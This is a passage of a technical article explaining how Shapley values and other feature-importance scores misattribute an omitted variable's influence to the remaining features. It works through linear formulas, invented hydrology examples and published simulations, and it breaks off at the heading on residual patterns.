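# Why Shapley values and other feature-importance scores mislead when a model omits a physically important variable

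## What feature-importance scores measure

A feature-importance score measures how much one input variable, or feature, matters to a predictive model. For a model that forecasts a river's flow, the features might be rainfall, air temperature and upstream snow depth. Random forests (averages over many decision trees), neural networks and similar models often predict well, but nobody can see from their internal numbers which inputs drive a prediction. Importance scores provide a ranking of the inputs. Engineers use it to find faults in a model or to discard useless inputs. Scientists often treat the fitted model as a stand-in for the data-generating process, the real mechanism that produces the data, and read the ranking as a list of what drives the river's flow. Whether that reading is justified depends first on what "important" means.

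### Three senses of "important"

In the lecture slides *Variable importance and explainable AI*, Owen (2022) distinguishes three senses of importance. A variable can be important because it causally affects the outcome, because it affects the model's fitted prediction ("mechanically", in Owen's term), or because omitting it makes the model fit worse.

A feature's causal importance, its mechanical importance in a model, and its importance for the model's fit can differ widely. Moving a barometer's needle by hand does not cause a storm, so the reading has no causal importance for the weather. But moving the needle does change the forecast of a model that relies on the reading, so the reading's mechanical importance is high. If the model also receives the reading of a second barometer on the same wall, dropping one of the two barely reduces accuracy, so that reading's importance for the fit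 is close to zero.

All three are legitimate things to ask about. In *Variable importance without impossible data*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023) trace the distinction to a 2003 paper by Jiang and Owen and focus mostly on the mechanical sense. They are concerned with decisions such as a refused loan, where an auditor would want to know that an algorithm relies heavily on a predictor, even one that may have no causal effect. A hydrologist usually wants the causal sense, which none of the standard scores measures. In *xplainfi*, a paper that introduces a software package for computing such scores, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) state that feature importance does not imply a causal effect.

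### The Shapley value

The best-known score, the Shapley value, comes from economics. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how a team should divide its earnings, given what every smaller team would have earned. His method credits each player with the average increase in earnings when that player joins, taken over every order in which the players could join one at a time. In an example from Owen's slides, players A, B and C would each earn 4 million dollars alone; A and B together would earn 9 million, A and C 10 million, B and C 11 million, and all three 15 million. A adds 4 million when joining first (two of the six possible orders), 5 million when joining after B alone, 6 million after C alone, and 4 million when joining last (two orders). A's Shapley value is the average, 4.5 million. B's is 5 million and C's 5.5 million.

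In general, let $D$ be the set of $d$ players and $v(S)$ the value that a subset $S$ produces, with $v(\varnothing)=0$. The Shapley value of player $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is what $j$ adds to $S$. The fraction is the share of all $d!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$. Only this formula satisfies four axioms:

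- **Efficiency:** the players' values add up to $v(D)$, with nothing left over.
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every subset receive the same value.
- **Dummy:** a player who adds nothing to any subset receives zero.
- **Additivity:** if two games combine into one by adding their payoffs, each player's values add up too.

Shapley used three axioms, according to the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Shapley value*; his version of efficiency also covered the dummy axiom. Additivity is the axiom that critics question. Mase and colleagues adopt it but find it "more debatable" than symmetry and dummy. Without additivity, the remaining axioms no longer determine a unique solution.

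### SHAP

To explain a prediction, let the features be the players and the prediction the payoff. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on earlier proposals of this kind and gave the family its name, SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. For one data point $x$, SHAP splits the gap between the model's prediction $f(x)$ and its average prediction:

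$$f(x)=E[f(X)]+\phi_1+\dots+\phi_d .$$

Unlike a team, which can play without C, a model with ten inputs needs all ten values to produce a prediction. Computing $v(S)$ therefore requires a rule for what the model would predict if only the features in $S$ were known. This rule is the value function, and two versions are used most often.

The *marginal* value function draws the unknown features from their overall distribution, regardless of the known values, and averages the resulting predictions: $v(S)=E[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$, where $\bar S$ is the set of features outside $S$. The *conditional* value function draws them only from cases that match the known values: $v(S)=E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$. Suppose a model predicts the output of rooftop solar panels from hours of sunshine and air temperature, and we know only that there were eight hours of sun. The marginal function draws temperatures from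 the whole year, including January frosts, while the conditional function draws them only from days with eight hours of sun.

The two rules agree when features are statistically independent. Otherwise the scores can differ a good deal, and statisticians dispute which rule to prefer. The label "SHAP value" covers both, so readers can't tell which quantity a paper computed if it reports only "SHAP values". Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional expectation, then simplify the computation by assuming that features are independent. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that the general-purpose algorithm, Kernel SHAP, therefore approximates marginal values. For models made of decision trees, according to the SHAP documentation, the software defaults to the marginal approach, under the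 name "interventional", if the user supplies a background dataset. Without one, it estimates the missing information from how many training examples went down each branch of the trees.

### The linear case

For a linear model, $f(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_dx_d$, the marginal Shapley value has a simple closed form. Averaging a linear function over the unknown features replaces each of them by its mean:

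$$v(S)=\beta_0+\sum_{k\in S}\beta_kx_k+\sum_{k\notin S}\beta_kE[X_k].$$

Now add feature $j$ to $S$. Every term stays as it was except the one for $j$, which changes from $\beta_jE[X_j]$ to $\beta_jx_j$. The increase is $\beta_j(x_j-E[X_j])$, and it is the same whichever features were already in $S$. Averaging over all orders therefore changes nothing, and

$$\phi_j=\beta_j\,(x_j-E[X_j]),$$

the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. Kumar and colleagues derive this for independent features. With the marginal value function it holds for correlated features as well, because the average of a linear function depends only on the means.

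An invented model predicts the solar panels' daily output in kilowatt-hours as $f = 3 + 2\times\text{sun} - 0.05\times\text{temperature}$. The temperature coefficient is negative because warm panels convert light slightly less efficiently. With averages of 5 hours of sun and 16 °C, the mean prediction is 12.2. On a day with 8 hours of sun and 26 °C, the model predicts 17.7. The Shapley value is $2\times(8-5)=+6$ for sunshine and $-0.05\times(26-16)=-0.5$ for temperature, which together account for the 5.5 difference from the mean. On a day with exactly 5 hours of sun, the value for sunshine would be zero, even though sunlight is the panels' only source of energy, because a Shapley value for a single prediction measures a feature's contribution to the departure from the average prediction, and in a linear model a feature at its average contributes nothing to that departure.

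### From single predictions to a ranking

Scores for a single prediction are called *local*, but scientific papers usually rank features by *global* importance. In the documentation for SHAP's bar plot, a feature's global importance is the mean of its absolute SHAP values over all the data points supplied. Taking absolute values keeps positive and negative contributions from cancelling. In the linear case, the result is the size of the coefficient times the feature's average distance from its mean. If sunshine is on average 2.5 hours from its mean and temperature is 6 °C from its mean, the solar model's global scores are 5 for sunshine and 0.3 for temperature. The ranking therefore depends on how much each feature varied in the data as well as on the coefficients, and a feature that barely varied will rank low however strong its physical effect.

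Averaging SHAP values across a dataset can also hide a feature's importance for individuals. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) uses a mortality dataset to show that a feature with a low global score can matter greatly for a few people, and proposes plotting every person's value as a dot beside the bar chart. More importantly for science, these averages depend only on the prediction function and make no use of the true outcomes, as *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) points out. The SHAP bar chart therefore shows how much each feature contributes to the model's predictions, whether or not those predictions are accurate.

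### Permutation importance, LOCO and gradients

Permutation importance does use the outcomes. The analyst keeps the fitted model fixed, shuffles the values of one feature across the data points, and records how much the prediction error grows. With $L$ for the loss (squared error, say) and $\tilde X_j$ for the shuffled feature,

$$\mathrm{PFI}_j=E\bigl[L(Y,f(\tilde X_j,X_{-j}))\bigr]-E\bigl[L(Y,f(X))\bigr],$$

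where $X_{-j}$ stands for all the other features. Leo Breiman introduced the method for random forests in 2001. It is cheap, since nobody has to refit anything, but the score still concerns the model's reliance on a feature. Ewald and colleagues give a stark example. Let $X_1$ be pure noise with variance 1, unrelated to the outcome, let $X_2$ be an exact copy of it, and let the model predict $X_1-X_2$, which is always zero. Shuffling $X_1$ breaks the cancellation and raises the expected squared error from 1 to 3. The permutation importance of $X_1$ is 2, for a feature that carries no information about the outcome.

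LOCO, short for "leave one covariate out" (covariate is another word for feature), requires refitting. The analyst trains the model again without feature $j$ and compares the errors:

$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j=E\bigl[L(Y,f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\bigr]-E\bigl[L(Y,f(X))\bigr],$$

with $f_{-j}$ for the refitted model. This is importance in the sense of fit, and it shares the weakness of the two barometers. In cancer prognosis, as van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, explain, adding gene data to a patient's clinical record often improves predictions disappointingly little. Where genes and clinical variables are highly correlated, the clinical variables make up for the missing genes, and a researcher may conclude too soon that the genes are irrelevant.

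Permutation importance and LOCO can rank features differently on the same data without either being wrong, because they measure different things. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (Bladen, 2025) describes the difference as "predictive sensitivity" versus "model necessity". Ewald and colleagues show the disagreement with 731 days of bicycle rentals and a random forest that explains 90% of the variance in the test data. Both methods put temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the record among the top six of twelve features, but in different orders.

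LOCO is also closely related to the Shapley formula. Let $v(S)$ be the best accuracy attainable with the features in $S$. LOCO is meant to estimate how much a feature adds to this accuracy when all the others are already included. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares this with the gain from a feature on its own, which can be large for a variable that is merely correlated with the real signal. A Shapley value computed from accuracy averages a feature's gain over every order in which the features can be added, including orders where it comes first or last.

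Gradient scores measure how fast the prediction changes when one input changes slightly. They take the size of the partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_j$ at a chosen point. The model has to be differentiable, and the features need comparable units, since a slope per metre is a thousand times a slope per millimetre. In a linear model, the derivative is the coefficient $\beta_j$. Integrated gradients, a refinement for neural networks, averages the derivative along the straight line from a baseline point to the data point and multiplies the average by the feature's change between the two points.

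### A fixed list of features

Each of these methods starts from a fixed list of features. The Shapley sum runs over subsets of that list, and the efficiency axiom requires the listed features to share the whole gap between the prediction and the average. An analyst can shuffle or delete only columns that exist, and can differentiate only with respect to the model's inputs. Kumar and colleagues note that the conditional value function can assign credit to a feature the model ignores if it is correlated with one the model uses, but that feature must still be in the analyst's data. The same limit applies to the scores Burk and colleagues describe, which target the best possible predictor rather than any single fitted model. Under squared error, that predictor is $E[Y\mid X]$, the average outcome given the features, which is a function only of the features in $X$. Owen's slides list "What about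 missing variables?" among the next steps.

If nobody recorded sunshine in the solar panel example, it would be an *omitted variable*, one that affects the outcome but is not among the features. It would also be a *confounder*, because it causes both a feature (warmer air) and the outcome (more electricity). Warm days tend to be sunny, so a model fitted to temperature alone will predict more electricity when the air is warmer. Temperature is then a *proxy*, a feature that predicts the outcome because it is correlated with the real driver. On the 26 °C day, its Shapley value would be positive, whereas the model with both features gave −0.5. An owner who took the score for a physical effect might wrongly conclude that heating the panels would produce more electricity. For linear models, an exact formula gives the size of the shift.

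Not every omitted variable is a confounder. Dirt on the glass also lowers the output, but if it builds up regardless of the temperature, leaving it out makes the predictions less accurate without causing its effect to be attributed to temperature.

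## How an omitted variable's influence is credited to the remaining features

### The bias in a linear model

Suppose the outcome follows

$$Y=bX+cZ+\varepsilon,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to $X$ and $Z$. An analyst who has no record of $Z$ fits a straight line to $X$ alone. The least-squares slope of that line is the covariance of $X$ and $Y$ divided by the variance of $X$. Replacing $Y$ by its true equation gives

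$$b^*=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(X,\;bX+cZ+\varepsilon)}{\mathrm{var}(X)}=b+c\,\frac{\mathrm{cov}(X,Z)}{\mathrm{var}(X)}.$$

The term added to $b$, called the omitted-variable bias, is the product of $c$, the effect of $Z$ on the outcome, and the slope of the line that best predicts $Z$ from $X$. If either factor is zero, there is no bias. Otherwise, $b^*$ is too high when the factors have the same sign and too low when their signs differ.

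In the statistics handout *Specification Error*, Williams (2015) checks the formula on 500 constructed data points with $b=3$, $c=2$, a covariance of 8 between $X$ and $Z$, and a variance of 16 for $X$. A regression on both variables recovers 3 and 2. Without $Z$, the coefficient of $X$ is 4, which is $3+2\times 8/16$. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.73 to 4.27 and excludes the true value of 3. More data would only narrow the interval around 4, since the formula does not depend on sample size.

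The bias carries over to the Shapley value without any further step. In a linear model, the marginal Shapley value is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, so

$$\phi_X=b\,(x-E[X])+c\,\frac{\mathrm{cov}(X,Z)}{\mathrm{var}(X)}\,(x-E[X]).$$

The first part is the value $X$ would have in a model that included $Z$. The second is the best linear estimate, from $X$ alone, of $Z$'s own contribution, $c\,(z-E[Z])$. The calculation is correct for the fitted model, but a reader who takes $b^*$ for $b$ will misinterpret it.

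### Runoff from a snowy basin

In an invented example, $Y$ is the daily runoff from a snow-covered basin, $X$ is evaporative demand (how much water the air could take up) and $Z$ is air temperature. $X$ and $Z$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8, because warm air can take up more water. Evaporation removes water from the basin and warmth melts snow, so the true equation is

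$$Y=-1\cdot X+2\cdot Z+\varepsilon,\qquad \mathrm{var}(\varepsilon)=0.2.$$

If nobody recorded the temperature, the coefficient of evaporative demand becomes $-1+2\times0.8=+0.6$.

Suppose demand is 1.5 and temperature is 1.2, the average for days with that much demand. In the model with both features, demand has a Shapley value of −1.5 and temperature has one of +2.4, so the prediction is 0.9 above average. The model without temperature makes the same prediction, but demand's Shapley value is now +0.9. All of demand's Shapley values change sign like this, and a hydrologist who took them to describe its physical effect would conclude that evaporation adds water to the river.

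How far the coefficient moves depends on the correlation between evaporative demand and temperature. The last column shows what would happen if demand had no effect on runoff.

| Correlation of $X$ and $Z$ | Fitted coefficient of $X$ if the true one is −1 | Fitted coefficient of $X$ if the true one is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | +0.6 | 1.6 |

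At a correlation of 0.8, a feature with no effect gets a coefficient of 1.6, most of temperature's true coefficient of 2. At 0.5, the bias exactly cancels the real effect of evaporative demand, and an analyst would discard it as useless. Omitting a variable can therefore hide a real driver as well as make an irrelevant feature look important. A dataset of 20 observations in Williams's handout comes close to showing a hidden driver. With education in the regression, each year of job experience raises income by 0.65 units, a clearly significant effect ($p=0.002$). Without education, which is slightly lower among those with more experience, the estimate falls to 0.48 and is not distinguishable from zero ($p=0.25$).

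### More than one remaining feature

When the model has several features, each one's coefficient includes part of the missing variable's influence. If $\delta_j$ is the coefficient of feature $j$ in a regression of $Z$ on all the remaining features, then feature $j$'s coefficient in the model is biased by $c\,\delta_j$, and the feature's marginal Shapley value shifts by $c\,\delta_j\,(x_j-E[X_j])$.

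A feature can therefore pick up bias even if it is uncorrelated with the missing variable. For example, we can add wind speed, again with mean 0 and variance 1, to the snowmelt model. Wind raises evaporative demand (correlation 0.5), is unrelated to temperature, and affects runoff only through evaporative demand. A model with all three features would give wind a coefficient of zero. Without temperature, the coefficients are +1.13 for demand and −1.07 for wind, so the two features appear almost equally important, and both scores are wrong. Wind's coefficient is negative because windy days tend to be cooler than calm days with the same evaporative demand, since wind accounts for some of that demand and warmth for less of it. Cooler days bring less melt.

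Adding a harmless-looking feature also made the score for demand worse, raising it from +0.6 to +1.13 when the true value was −1. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* that a feature's importance depends heavily on which other variables the model includes, and that observational datasets often lack essential ones.

### Flexible models

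A random forest or neural network has no single coefficient that could be biased, but the same thing happens to the whole fitted function. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, assume that the effects of $X$ and $Z$ on the average outcome add up, and allow each to have any shape:

$$E[Y\mid X,Z]=\beta_0+f_X(X)+f_Z(Z).$$

The best model that lacks $Z$, under squared error, predicts the average of this expression given $X$:

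$$E[Y\mid X]=\beta_0+f_X(X)+E[f_Z(Z)\mid X].$$

The last term, $E[f_Z(Z)\mid X]$, is the bias, which is the average effect of $Z$ among cases with a given value of $X$. If all the relationships are linear, it reduces to the linear formula. A more powerful model does not remove the bias, because it only estimates this term more accurately.

Shapley values satisfy the additivity axiom, so the values for this fitted function are the values for $f_X$ plus the values for the bias term. Sun, Xia and Liu (2024), in *Data-Faithful Feature Attribution*, prove a matching result for conditional Shapley values and work through a toy case. Ability is uniform between 0 and 1, education is ability plus another uniform random number, working time is uniform between 0 and 1, and income is education times working time, plus ability. Consider a person with education 1.5 and working time 1. People with that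 much education have an average ability of 0.75, against 0.5 in the population, and a model without ability credits the extra 0.25 to education. Education's Shapley value rises from 0.375 to 0.625. (The paper prints 0.625 and 0.875, because one of the averages in its table is 0.5 where its equations give 1. The excess of 0.25 is the same.)

When the input is an image, the remaining features may contain nearly everything needed to reconstruct the missing variable. Pfeuffer and colleagues describe a network that predicts alcohol misuse from brain scans. Sex correlates with misuse for social and behavioural reasons, and a network can infer sex from a scan, so it assigns a higher probability of misuse to any male-looking brain, even one that shows no sign of the disorder. In experiments with simulated images, networks trained without the confounder gave estimates of the image's effect that varied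 with the confounder's strength, while networks that included it as a control variable converged on the true effect.

Ordinary features can also stand in for an omitted variable when combined. *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* warns that several features, each only slightly predictive of a person's gender, may together predict it accurately. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) notes that this is why deleting a protected attribute from the inputs generally fails to prevent discrimination.

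Importance scores also depend on the number of proxies. Suppose a runoff model omits temperature but contains ten other measurements. Each has a correlation of 0.5 with temperature, they are related to one another only through temperature, and none affects runoff. One proxy alone would capture 25% of the variance of temperature and get a coefficient of 1.0. All ten capture 77%, and each gets a coefficient of about 0.31. Together the proxies reconstruct temperature fairly well, but the bar chart shows ten minor features, and a real driver with a coefficient of 0.5 would rank above them all.

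Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* how an analyst can sometimes expose such hidden dependence. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people, and deliberately left out body mass index. Body mass index had a marginal Shapley value of zero but a nonzero conditional value, which they could compute only because the survey had recorded it for everyone.

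When the missing variable has been recorded, a popular repair is to remove its correlation with the model's predictions, as many methods from the fairness literature do with an unwanted variable. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that this generally leaves omitted-variable bias in place. In the snowmelt model, for example, the prediction without temperature is $0.6x$. Subtracting the part that temperature predicts leaves $0.6\,(x-0.8z)$, which is uncorrelated with temperature. But the true effect of the part of evaporative demand that temperature does not explain is $-1\,(x-0.8z)$, so the sign is still wrong.

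### Missing variables that are unrelated or that interact

If $Z$ is uncorrelated with $X$, omitting it from a one-feature linear model reduces accuracy but does not bias the coefficient of $X$. When Williams repeats his constructed example with uncorrelated variables, the coefficient of $X$ is 3 with or without $Z$, but omitting $Z$ lowers the share of variance explained from 0.675 to 0.468. If the correlation in the snowmelt example were zero, evaporative demand would keep its coefficient of −1, but the omission would raise the unexplained variance from 0.2 to 4.2.

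A flexible model has zero bias only under a stronger condition, that $E[f_Z(Z)\mid X]$ is the same for every value of $X$. The day of the year, counted from 1 to 365, has only a weak linear correlation with air temperature, since temperature rises in the first half of the year and falls in the second. A linear model can therefore infer little about temperature from it, but a random forest can learn the whole seasonal curve, and the day of the year then ranks as a leading driver of snowmelt.

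Matters get more complicated when the effect of $X$ depends on $Z$. Add the term $0.5\,XZ$ to the snowmelt equation, so that evaporative demand reduces runoff less on warm days. When demand is $x$, temperature averages $0.8x$, and the best prediction without temperature becomes

$$E[Y\mid X=x]=0.6x+0.4x^2.$$

A plot of demand's Shapley values against demand would bend upwards, with values of +1.4 at $x=1.5$ and −0.4 at $x=-1.5$, although the true relation at any fixed temperature is a straight line. In *On the Ambiguity of Interaction and Nonlinear Main Effects*, Matuschek and Kliegl (2015) derive both this false curve and the reverse error, in which an interaction appears where none exists because the true effect of $X$ is curved and the analyst fits only linear terms and a product term.

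Survey data on 7,748 American children and the years of schooling they expected to complete illustrate the second error. The mother's and father's education had a correlation of about 0.67. In a model with straight-line effects, the interaction between the parents' education was positive (+0.017), as if two educated parents raised expectations by more than the sum of their separate effects. Adding a squared term for each parent made the interaction negative (−0.012), and using fully flexible curves instead made it disappear.

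A missing variable that interacts with $X$ can make Shapley values wrong even when the two are independent. The model then fits the correct average slope, which is −1 in the snowmelt example. But with the interaction term, the slope is zero on a very warm day ($z=2$) and −2 on a very cold one ($z=-2$), so the Shapley values for those days are wrong.

### A simulation with two hidden variables

The SHAP documentation contains a worked example of these errors. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues used equations to simulate 10,000 customers of a subscription business. They trained a model to predict who would renew, using XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees. The model received eight features: discount, advertising spend, monthly usage, time since the last upgrade, bugs reported, interactions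 with the customer, sales calls and the state of the regional economy. The researchers withheld two variables that affect renewal, the customer's need for the product and the number of bugs the customer ran into.

Because they had written the equations, they could also compute each feature's true causal effect. They fixed the feature at different values, regenerated the customers for each value, and recorded how the renewal rate changed.

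| Feature | SHAP pattern | True causal effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More reports, more likely to renew | None |
| Discount | Larger discount, less likely to renew | Small and positive |
| Advertising spend | More spending, more likely to renew | None |
| Economy | Stronger economy, more likely to renew | Positive, close to the SHAP pattern |

Discount, advertising spend and bugs reported were the top three features in the SHAP bar chart. Two of them had no effect, and the effect of the third had the wrong sign.

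Customers' need for the product, which is hidden from the model, explains the results for bugs and discounts. Customers who need the product more use it more, run into more bugs, report a larger share of them, and are much more likely to renew. Running into a bug makes renewal slightly less likely and reporting it has no effect, but the number of reports is a proxy for need, which has a much larger effect on renewal. Discounts are negatively correlated with need because the simulated sales staff offer larger ones to customers who seem less interested.

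In the published code, an increase of one unit in product need, about one standard deviation, adds 1.26 to the log-odds of renewal. The largest possible discount, 50%, adds 0.175, and each bug encountered subtracts 0.0175. Here $c$ is large and $b$ is small, so even a moderate correlation can reverse a sign. Double machine learning, a method designed to estimate causal effects, also gives discounts a large negative effect when it adjusts for all seven other features, so measuring those features does not solve the problem.

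The importance score for advertising spend was misleading for a reason other than an omitted variable. Advertising spend depends on monthly usage and the time since the last upgrade, and the model included both. XGBoost tends to produce simple models, so it used advertising spend, which summarises these two real drivers in one column.

The model credited the economy with the correct effect because the simulation draws the economy's value at random, independently of the other seven features and the hidden variables, so none of their influence is credited to it. Dillon and colleagues point out that an analyst with real data could check whether a feature overlaps with other measured features, but only knowledge of the business can rule out overlap with something unmeasured. They add that such independence is rare outside experimental data.

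### Wages and ability

A second simulation, scikit-learn's *Failure of Machine Learning to infer causal effects*, comes from the documentation of a widely used Python library for machine learning. It generates hourly wages for 10,000 people from the equation

$$\text{wage}=0.2\,\text{experience}+1.0\,\text{parent's wage}+2.0\,\text{degree}+5.0\,\text{ability}+\text{noise},$$

where "degree" is 1 for people with a college degree and 0 for everyone else. Abler people are more likely to have one. A linear regression on all four features recovers the true coefficients and explains 97.5% of the variance in wages in the test data. Without ability, it still explains 96.8%, but the coefficient of the degree is too high. The settings in the code imply a gap in average ability of about 0.19 between people with and without degrees. Multiplied by 5, that adds almost 1 to the coefficient, so a degree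 worth 2.0 an hour appears to be worth about 3.0.

Omitting ability reduces accuracy so little because ability accounts for only a small part of the differences in wages, most of which come from the parent's wage. The effect of a degree is also small compared with those differences, so leaving out a variable that barely improves the fit can inflate the estimate of that effect by half.

Sun and colleagues looked for the same error in real data, a sample of 758 young American workers that economists have used since the 1970s to study the returns to schooling. They trained a model without any measure of ability and computed the SHAP values for one to five years of education. They then trained a second model that also included two stand-ins for ability, an IQ score and a test of knowledge about the world of work, and used its SHAP values as the benchmark. The first model's values differed from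 the benchmark by 55% to 57%, which they interpret as an overestimate of the returns to education. How much of that difference is an error depends on whether schooling itself improves the test scores.

### When the missing variable lies on the path

So far $Z$ has influenced $X$, or the two have shared a cause. Suppose instead that $X$ causes $Z$ and $Z$ causes $Y$, as when warm air melts snow and the meltwater raises the river. A runoff model that includes air temperature but not the amount of meltwater omits an important variable, and the formula still gives the coefficient of temperature as $b+c\,\mathrm{cov}(X,Z)/\mathrm{var}(X)$. If nothing else confounds the relation, the second term is the effect of temperature through meltwater, and $b$ is its effect through everything else. Their sum is the total effect of temperature, the amount by which runoff would change if the air warmed by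 one unit and the snow melted accordingly. A hydrologist who wants to know how a warmer spring would affect runoff needs this "biased" coefficient, because adding meltwater to the model would make temperature look less important than it is.

In the subscription simulation, a sales call makes renewal more likely directly, but also indirectly, because it leads to further interactions and increases the customer's need for the product. According to the equations in the code, only about an eighth of the total effect is direct. When the model included both sales calls and interactions, the SHAP values for sales calls were too low because much of the credit went to interactions. Dillon and colleagues then trained a model on sales calls alone, and its SHAP values agreed better with the true causal effect.

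If temperature affected runoff only by raising evaporative demand, $c$ would be zero, and omitting temperature would not distort the score for demand either. Pfeuffer and colleagues likewise say that only $Z$'s *direct* effect on the outcome, the part that bypasses $X$, biases the estimate for $X$.

The covariances can be identical in all these arrangements, so the data alone cannot show whether the added term is an error. In the wage data, according to scikit-learn's documentation, IQ tests inadvertently measure education too. If an extra year at school raises a person's score, the score lies partly on the path from education to income, and a model that includes it gives education too little credit. Sun and colleagues' benchmark would then be too low, and the true error of the model without test scores would be smaller than 55%.

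## Why the scores give no sign that a variable is missing

### Shapley values always add up

Because of the efficiency axiom, the snowmelt model's scores leave no unexplained remainder, even when the model lacks air temperature. If the features are added to the model one at a time, the first contributes $v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)$, the next $v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})$, and so on. Every intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so in any order the contributions sum to $v(D)-v(\varnothing)$, the prediction minus the average prediction. Averaging over the orders leaves that sum unchanged, and the sum does not include the actual runoff.

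Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its mean prediction, even when the prediction is badly wrong. On a day when evaporative demand is 1.5 and temperature is average, expected runoff is 1.5 below its mean. The model without temperature predicts 0.9 above the mean, an error of 2.4. Demand's Shapley value of +0.9 accounts for the model's entire departure from the mean, so the scores give no sign of the error.

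Converting the scores to percentages makes them more misleading. In the model with both features, the mean absolute Shapley values are 0.80 for demand and 1.60 for temperature, or 33% and 67% of the total. Without temperature, demand's score falls to 0.48, but its share rises to 100%.

Mase and colleagues mention a suggestion that the efficiency axiom might be a requirement where the law entitles people to an explanation. But the axiom guarantees only that the scores fully account for the model's prediction, so they can still leave out a variable that affects the river.

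### Two worlds with the same data

Dropping the efficiency axiom would not help, because a feature can have quite different effects in two worlds that produce identical data.

Suppose all the variables in the snowmelt example are normally distributed and nobody has recorded temperature. Call this the snowmelt world. In another world, the direct world, temperature has no effect on runoff and evaporative demand increases it:

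$$Y=0.6X+\eta,\qquad \mathrm{var}(\eta)=1.64.$$

Since $X$ and $Y$ are jointly normal with mean zero, their two variances and their covariance determine their joint distribution. The variance of $X$ is 1 in both worlds. In the snowmelt world, the variance of $Y$ is $1+4-3.2+0.2=2$ and the covariance is $-1+2\times0.8=0.6$. In the direct world, the variance of $Y$ is $0.36+1.64=2$ and the covariance is again 0.6.

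An analyst could not tell the two worlds apart by collecting more data on $X$ and $Y$. The best model is $0.6x$ in both. Every importance score depends only on the model and the data, so demand has the same scores in both worlds, with a gradient of 0.6, a Shapley value of $0.6x$, a permutation importance of 0.72 and a LOCO score of 0.36. But raising demand by one unit while holding temperature fixed lowers runoff by 1 in the snowmelt world and raises it by 0.6 in the direct world.

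Many other worlds fit the same data:

| Effect of $X$ on $Y$ | Effect of the unrecorded $Z$ on $Y$ | Correlation of $X$ and $Z$ | Variance of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | any | 1.64 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.44 |
| −1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| −5 | 5.66 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

If the correlation with $Z$ can be as close to 1 as we like, the effect of $X$ can be any number. *Copula-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) finds more generally that confounding bias in the linear-normal model is unbounded when there is a single treatment (a feature whose effect is in question). When several treatments share hidden causes, the correlations among the treatments can carry enough information about those causes to bound the bias.

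This argument is standard in the literature on causal inference. *Causality and Generalizability* (Jakobsen, 2021) gives two linear models with a hidden variable that imply the same distribution of $X$ and $Y$ but different effects. According to *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a correlation in such models can always come from either a causal effect or a common cause. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls the assumption of no hidden confounding "fundamentally untestable without additional assumptions".

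If we assume nothing about the form of the relationships between variables, we cannot separate an effect from confounding without an experiment, whether or not the data are normally distributed. Take any dataset, and suppose that $X$ is an exact copy of a hidden variable $Z$, and that $Y$ depends only on $Z$, in the same way it seemed to depend on $X$. The data would be the same, but $X$ would have no effect on $Y$. Some assumptions do make the separation possible. *Controlling for discrete unmeasured confounding in nonlinear causal models* (2024) lists several approaches that rely on such assumptions, including some for linear models and some for models with additive noise.

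A hydrologist would reject the direct world because evaporation removes water from a basin. But that knowledge comes from physics, and machine learning is most attractive where nobody knows the answer in advance.

### Accuracy and unexplained variance

Testing the model on held-out data (data not used for training) would not reveal the missing variable. The share of variance explained, $R^2$, would be $0.36/2=0.18$ in both worlds, because the correlation between demand and temperature is the same in the held-out data as in the training data.

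An $R^2$ of 0.18 is low enough to make anyone suspicious, and some importance scores do reflect it. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, apply the Shapley formula to accuracy instead of predictions. Their method, SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), uses the value function

$$v(S)=E\bigl[L(f_\varnothing,Y)\bigr]-E\bigl[L(f_S(X_S),Y)\bigr],$$

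where $f_\varnothing$ is the average prediction and $f_S$ is the model's expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. SAGE values add up to the total reduction in error. Here that total is $2-1.64=0.36$, all of it credited to demand, and a reader who compares it with the variance of runoff will see that 1.64 remains unexplained.

The reader can't tell what the 1.64 consists of. In the snowmelt world, 1.44 of it comes from temperature and 0.20 is noise. In the direct world it is all noise, and no further measurement would reduce it. Covert and colleagues found that SAGE can help identify corrupted features when a model performs unexpectedly badly, but it scores only the model's inputs, which don't include the missing variable.

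A model can also predict accurately when an important variable is missing. In scikit-learn's wage simulation, the model that overstated the value of a degree explained nearly all of the variance in wages.

### Patterns in the residuals

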